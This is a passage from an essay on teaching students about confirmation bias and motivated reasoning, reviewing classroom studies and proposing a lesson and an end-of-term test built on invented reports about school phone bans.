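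In the presentations these students later gave, 49% of the sources supported their own conclusion, compared with 63% the year before, when the course did not include the lesson. The sources were also more reliable. But the two groups had only 12 and 11 students, and they may have differed in other ways, since the researchers compared different years instead of assigning students at random. An even balance of sources also isn't always a good sign, because on some questions nearly all the good evidence supports one side. Still, after learning about confirmation bias, these students cited more evidence against their own conclusions, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky feared.

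### What to teach first and what to leave out

Yudkowsky advised teaching confirmation bias and motivated reasoning before other biases. This is plausible and requires no extra teaching, but no published trial appears to have compared different orders. Explaining why people overlook their own biases has a little more support, since lessons on naive realism and the limits of introspection made people somewhat more modest in their answers to questionnaires. A teacher could also copy Hane and Brister by giving students a task that may reveal a bias before naming it.

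The case against long lists of biases is stronger. *Memorizing Lists of Cognitive Biases Won't Help*, by Mike Caulfield, responds to a tweet that recommended a list of more than 200 biases to people who wanted to think better. Caulfield expects anyone who memorises the list to use it mainly for motivated reasoning. He imagines a man who says that separating migrant families at the border isn't a problem, because people who are upset about it are just showing "the salience effect", the tendency to pay more attention to whatever is striking.

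Caulfield points out that paying attention to striking things is usually sensible, especially in personal life. It becomes unreliable when judging a whole country, where so many striking things happen that anyone can mislead people by choosing which ones to show. He would therefore teach students which rules of thumb suit which situations. For instance, after reading a moving story about one school that banned phones, a student could ask what happened at other schools that did the same.

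In *Natural-Born Arguers*, Mercier, Boudry and colleagues (2017) recommend exposing students to arguments that challenge their positions. They are sceptical of teaching the names of fallacies, because a student can't tell from the name alone whether a particular argument is bad. They give the example of someone who took a pill yesterday, feels better today and concludes that the pill works. Textbooks call this a fallacy, but it may be good reasoning if the pill usually helps and the illness rarely clears up so quickly. The same problem applies equally to teaching the names of biases. They also warn that teaching people about biases "can backfire", but the work they cite for this studied how people perceive bias in themselves and others, and did not test a lesson.

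There is better evidence for having students practise a few rules, from Bishop's course and the Pittsburgh detective game. But students also need to practise the rules on evidence that supports their own views, or they may use them only against results they dislike.

### Reasoning with people who disagree

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning serves mainly to produce and evaluate arguments in discussion with others. That would explain why people think mostly of arguments for their own side, since making the other side's case would persuade nobody, and they can leave it to their opponents to point out weaknesses. Someone reasoning alone has no opponent to do this. This suggests that teachers should have students reason with classmates who disagree with them.

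Dacey (2020) reviews the evidence for the theory and considers what it means for critical thinking courses in *Come Now, Let Us Reason Together*. In one study, groups solved a logic puzzle about 80% of the time, compared with 10% for people working alone. In another, researchers showed people their own arguments as if someone else had written them. Participants who didn't notice the trick rejected their own arguments more than half the time, and were more likely to reject them when the answer was wrong. A teacher could similarly give students their own unsigned paragraphs to criticise a few weeks after they wrote them.

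A student who finds the right answer to a logic puzzle can prove it to the rest of the group, but nobody can prove in a classroom discussion that phone bans raise marks. *Natural born arguers* describes a three-year school programme that is closer to what teachers need. Students prepared arguments in small groups and then debated students defending the other side. At the end they wrote an essay on euthanasia, which the programme had not specifically covered, and produced many more two-sided arguments than students who had taken ordinary philosophy classes.

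Requiring students to include counterarguments does not ensure that they weigh them fairly. In *Helping Students Overcome Confirmation Bias*, Marx (2018) writes from his experience of teaching argumentative essays that students often misrepresent counterarguments or brush them aside. Some have told him they thought that being wrong about any point would put them on the wrong side. He suggests grading students on how fairly they assess their sources before they start arguing for anything, and requiring them to concede at least one point, but he has not tested either idea in a trial.

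If one-sided reasoning helps groups, teaching individuals to be less one-sided might make groups reason worse. Maynes answers that a course should improve the individual student, whose confirmation bias makes her less likely to find the truth for herself. Dacey thinks teachers rarely have to choose between helping the student and helping the group, because when a group settles a question by argument, its members normally learn both the answer and the reasons for it.

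When people already agree, discussion tends to make them more extreme, so a teacher needs to know students' opinions before grouping them. *Natural born arguers*, by Mercier and colleagues, recommends groups of no more than four or five, in which students feel free to speak and to change their minds, and stick to the arguments instead of attacking each other. Mercier and colleagues say that their advice on teaching is more speculative than their account of the experiments. Dacey says that people anticipate objections better when they have to justify themselves to an audience with mixed views. When they know that everyone in the audience thinks alike, they tend to say what the audience wants to hear or stick to their own position. This is a reason for teachers to keep their own opinions to themselves.

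### Understanding opponents and judging them fairly

Richard Paul wanted students to reconstruct rival points of view and test them against each other, partly to make them fair-minded. In *Dialogical and Dialectical Thinking* (2022), an article republished from his archives, he argues that students learn best through extended exchanges between different points of view.

Mitchell objects that Paul confuses understanding how another person sees things with caring about that person. A swindler has to understand his victim very well. Mitchell concludes that even very bad people can be highly effective critical thinkers.

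A student doesn't have to care about her opponents to judge evidence evenly, but Mitchell's objection still matters because understanding them doesn't guarantee that she will. She could learn the best arguments against phone bans just to find their weak points, and never look for weak points in her own arguments. Paul's exercises would then have made her better at the one-sided criticism he complained about. Teachers can guard against this by marking how strictly students examine their own side, as well as how accurately they describe the other.

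Another proposal, from C. S. Lewis, is to make students answer an argument before they explain why someone believes it. *Natural born arguers* gives similar advice to avoid personal attacks, but no study seems to have tested either idea as a classroom rule. Lewis's rule also needs an exception for claims that students have to take on trust, because an author's motives are relevant there. A workable version might let students call an author biased only if they have first written down what the author's method can and can't show, and also consider whether an author they agree with is biased.

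### A lesson from start to finish

A teacher could combine several of these proposals in a two-period lesson. A week beforehand, students fill in a questionnaire on several school policies. Among other things, they say whether they support phone bans and how sure they are, from 0 to 100.

The teacher then writes two invented one-page reports. In the first, twenty schools in one county ban phones, and average marks rise by 4 points the following year. In the second, twenty schools in another county do the same, and marks fall by 4 points. Neither report compares these schools with schools that allowed phones. Each ends with a note that its author has written a newspaper column defending the report's conclusion. Half the class gets these reports. For the other half, the teacher swaps the results and the columns defending them, so that marks fall in the first county and rise in the second. The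 swap keeps either side from benefiting if one report happens to be more convincing.

Students work alone, grading each report from 0 to 10 on how well its method tests whether bans affect marks and listing their criticisms. The teacher should not ask how likely each conclusion is to be true, because a student with good reasons for supporting bans could fairly give different answers for the two reports, even though the missing comparison is equally serious in both.

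Suppose the student gives the welcome report 7 and criticises it only for covering a single year. She gives the unwelcome one 3, and writes that it had no comparison schools, covered a single year and had a biased author. She joins a group of four, with two supporters of bans and two opponents. They combine their criticisms into one list and check each one against both reports. The opponents have probably noticed that the report she liked had no comparison schools either. The group sets aside remarks about the authors until it has agreed on what the methods can show. When it returns to those remarks, it finds that both authors have written columns, so this can't be a reason to trust one report more.

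In the second period, students get the same two reports with the conclusions swapped and grade them again without looking at their earlier grades. The student now reads that marks fell in the county where the report first said they rose. If she was grading only the method, she has no reason to give that report less than 7. Wanting to give it 3 suggests that the conclusion affected her first grade. She would probably have missed this by asking herself whether she was fair.

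Some students will remember their earlier grades and repeat them to look consistent, so the first round is a better measure of bias. The teacher shows the class its average first-round grades for welcome and unwelcome reports, separately for supporters and opponents of bans. She introduces the term "confirmation bias" only afterward, so if the averages show it, the students' first example is their own grading.

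Students might now give both reports a 7, which would be consistent but still wrong. Or they might decide that all research is worthless. To discourage both responses, the teacher explains why the missing comparison matters and hands out a third report, in which twenty of forty schools were chosen by lottery to ban phones and the researchers compared them with the other twenty. Each student gets a version with a result she won't like. She grades the method, then says how sure she now is about phone bans and why. If she gives this report a 3 as well, she has learned to reject studies without judging their methods.

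No published trial appears to have tested this whole lesson. The swapped conclusions let students see the question from the 1984 experiment on paper, and the review of their own grades resembles Hane and Brister's homework. The combination could plausibly work, but a teacher would have to check.

### A test for selective dismissal at the end of term

Fisher (1991), in *Testing Fairmindedness*, quotes a handbook in which Paul says that critical thinkers must be able to consider the strengths and weaknesses of opposing views. An essay question could test whether students can do this. But a student might describe the strengths of a view perfectly and still dismiss every study that supports it, so the teacher also needs to see how the student judges evidence on both sides.

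At the start and end of term, students could grade eight short reports on a question the lessons haven't covered, such as whether homework raises marks, after the teacher has recorded their opinions on it. Four reports are sound and four have a serious flaw, and half of each kind support the student's view. As in the lesson, each report has two versions with opposite results. The teacher uses a different set of reports at the end of term, and gives half the class the two sets in reverse order in case one set is easier. These invented figures show a class's average grades out of 10.

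| | Sound, welcome | Sound, unwelcome | Flawed, welcome | Flawed, unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of term | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| End of term | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The teacher can calculate two numbers from each row. The first is how much higher students grade sound reports than flawed ones, which rises from 2 points to 3. An ordinary exam would measure only this, so the course would look like a success. The second is how much higher they grade welcome reports than unwelcome ones of the same quality, which rises from 1 point to 2. The students have become better at spotting flaws but also more one-sided. The teacher should also read the students' reasons for low grades and count how often they blame the author's bias in welcome and in unwelcome reports.

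Students who recognise the test will try to look fair, so it is best to set it as a reading exercise in another teacher's class, much as the researchers in Paris did with their racing case. For comparison, a class that hasn't yet taken the course should also do both tests.

Eight grades are too few to show whether a particular student is biased, so the result shouldn't count towards her mark. The test is imprecise even for whole classes. If the change in the gap between students' grades for welcome and unwelcome reports has a standard deviation of 2 points, a teacher comparing two classes of 25 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.6 points between them. With four such classes in each group, she would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 points.
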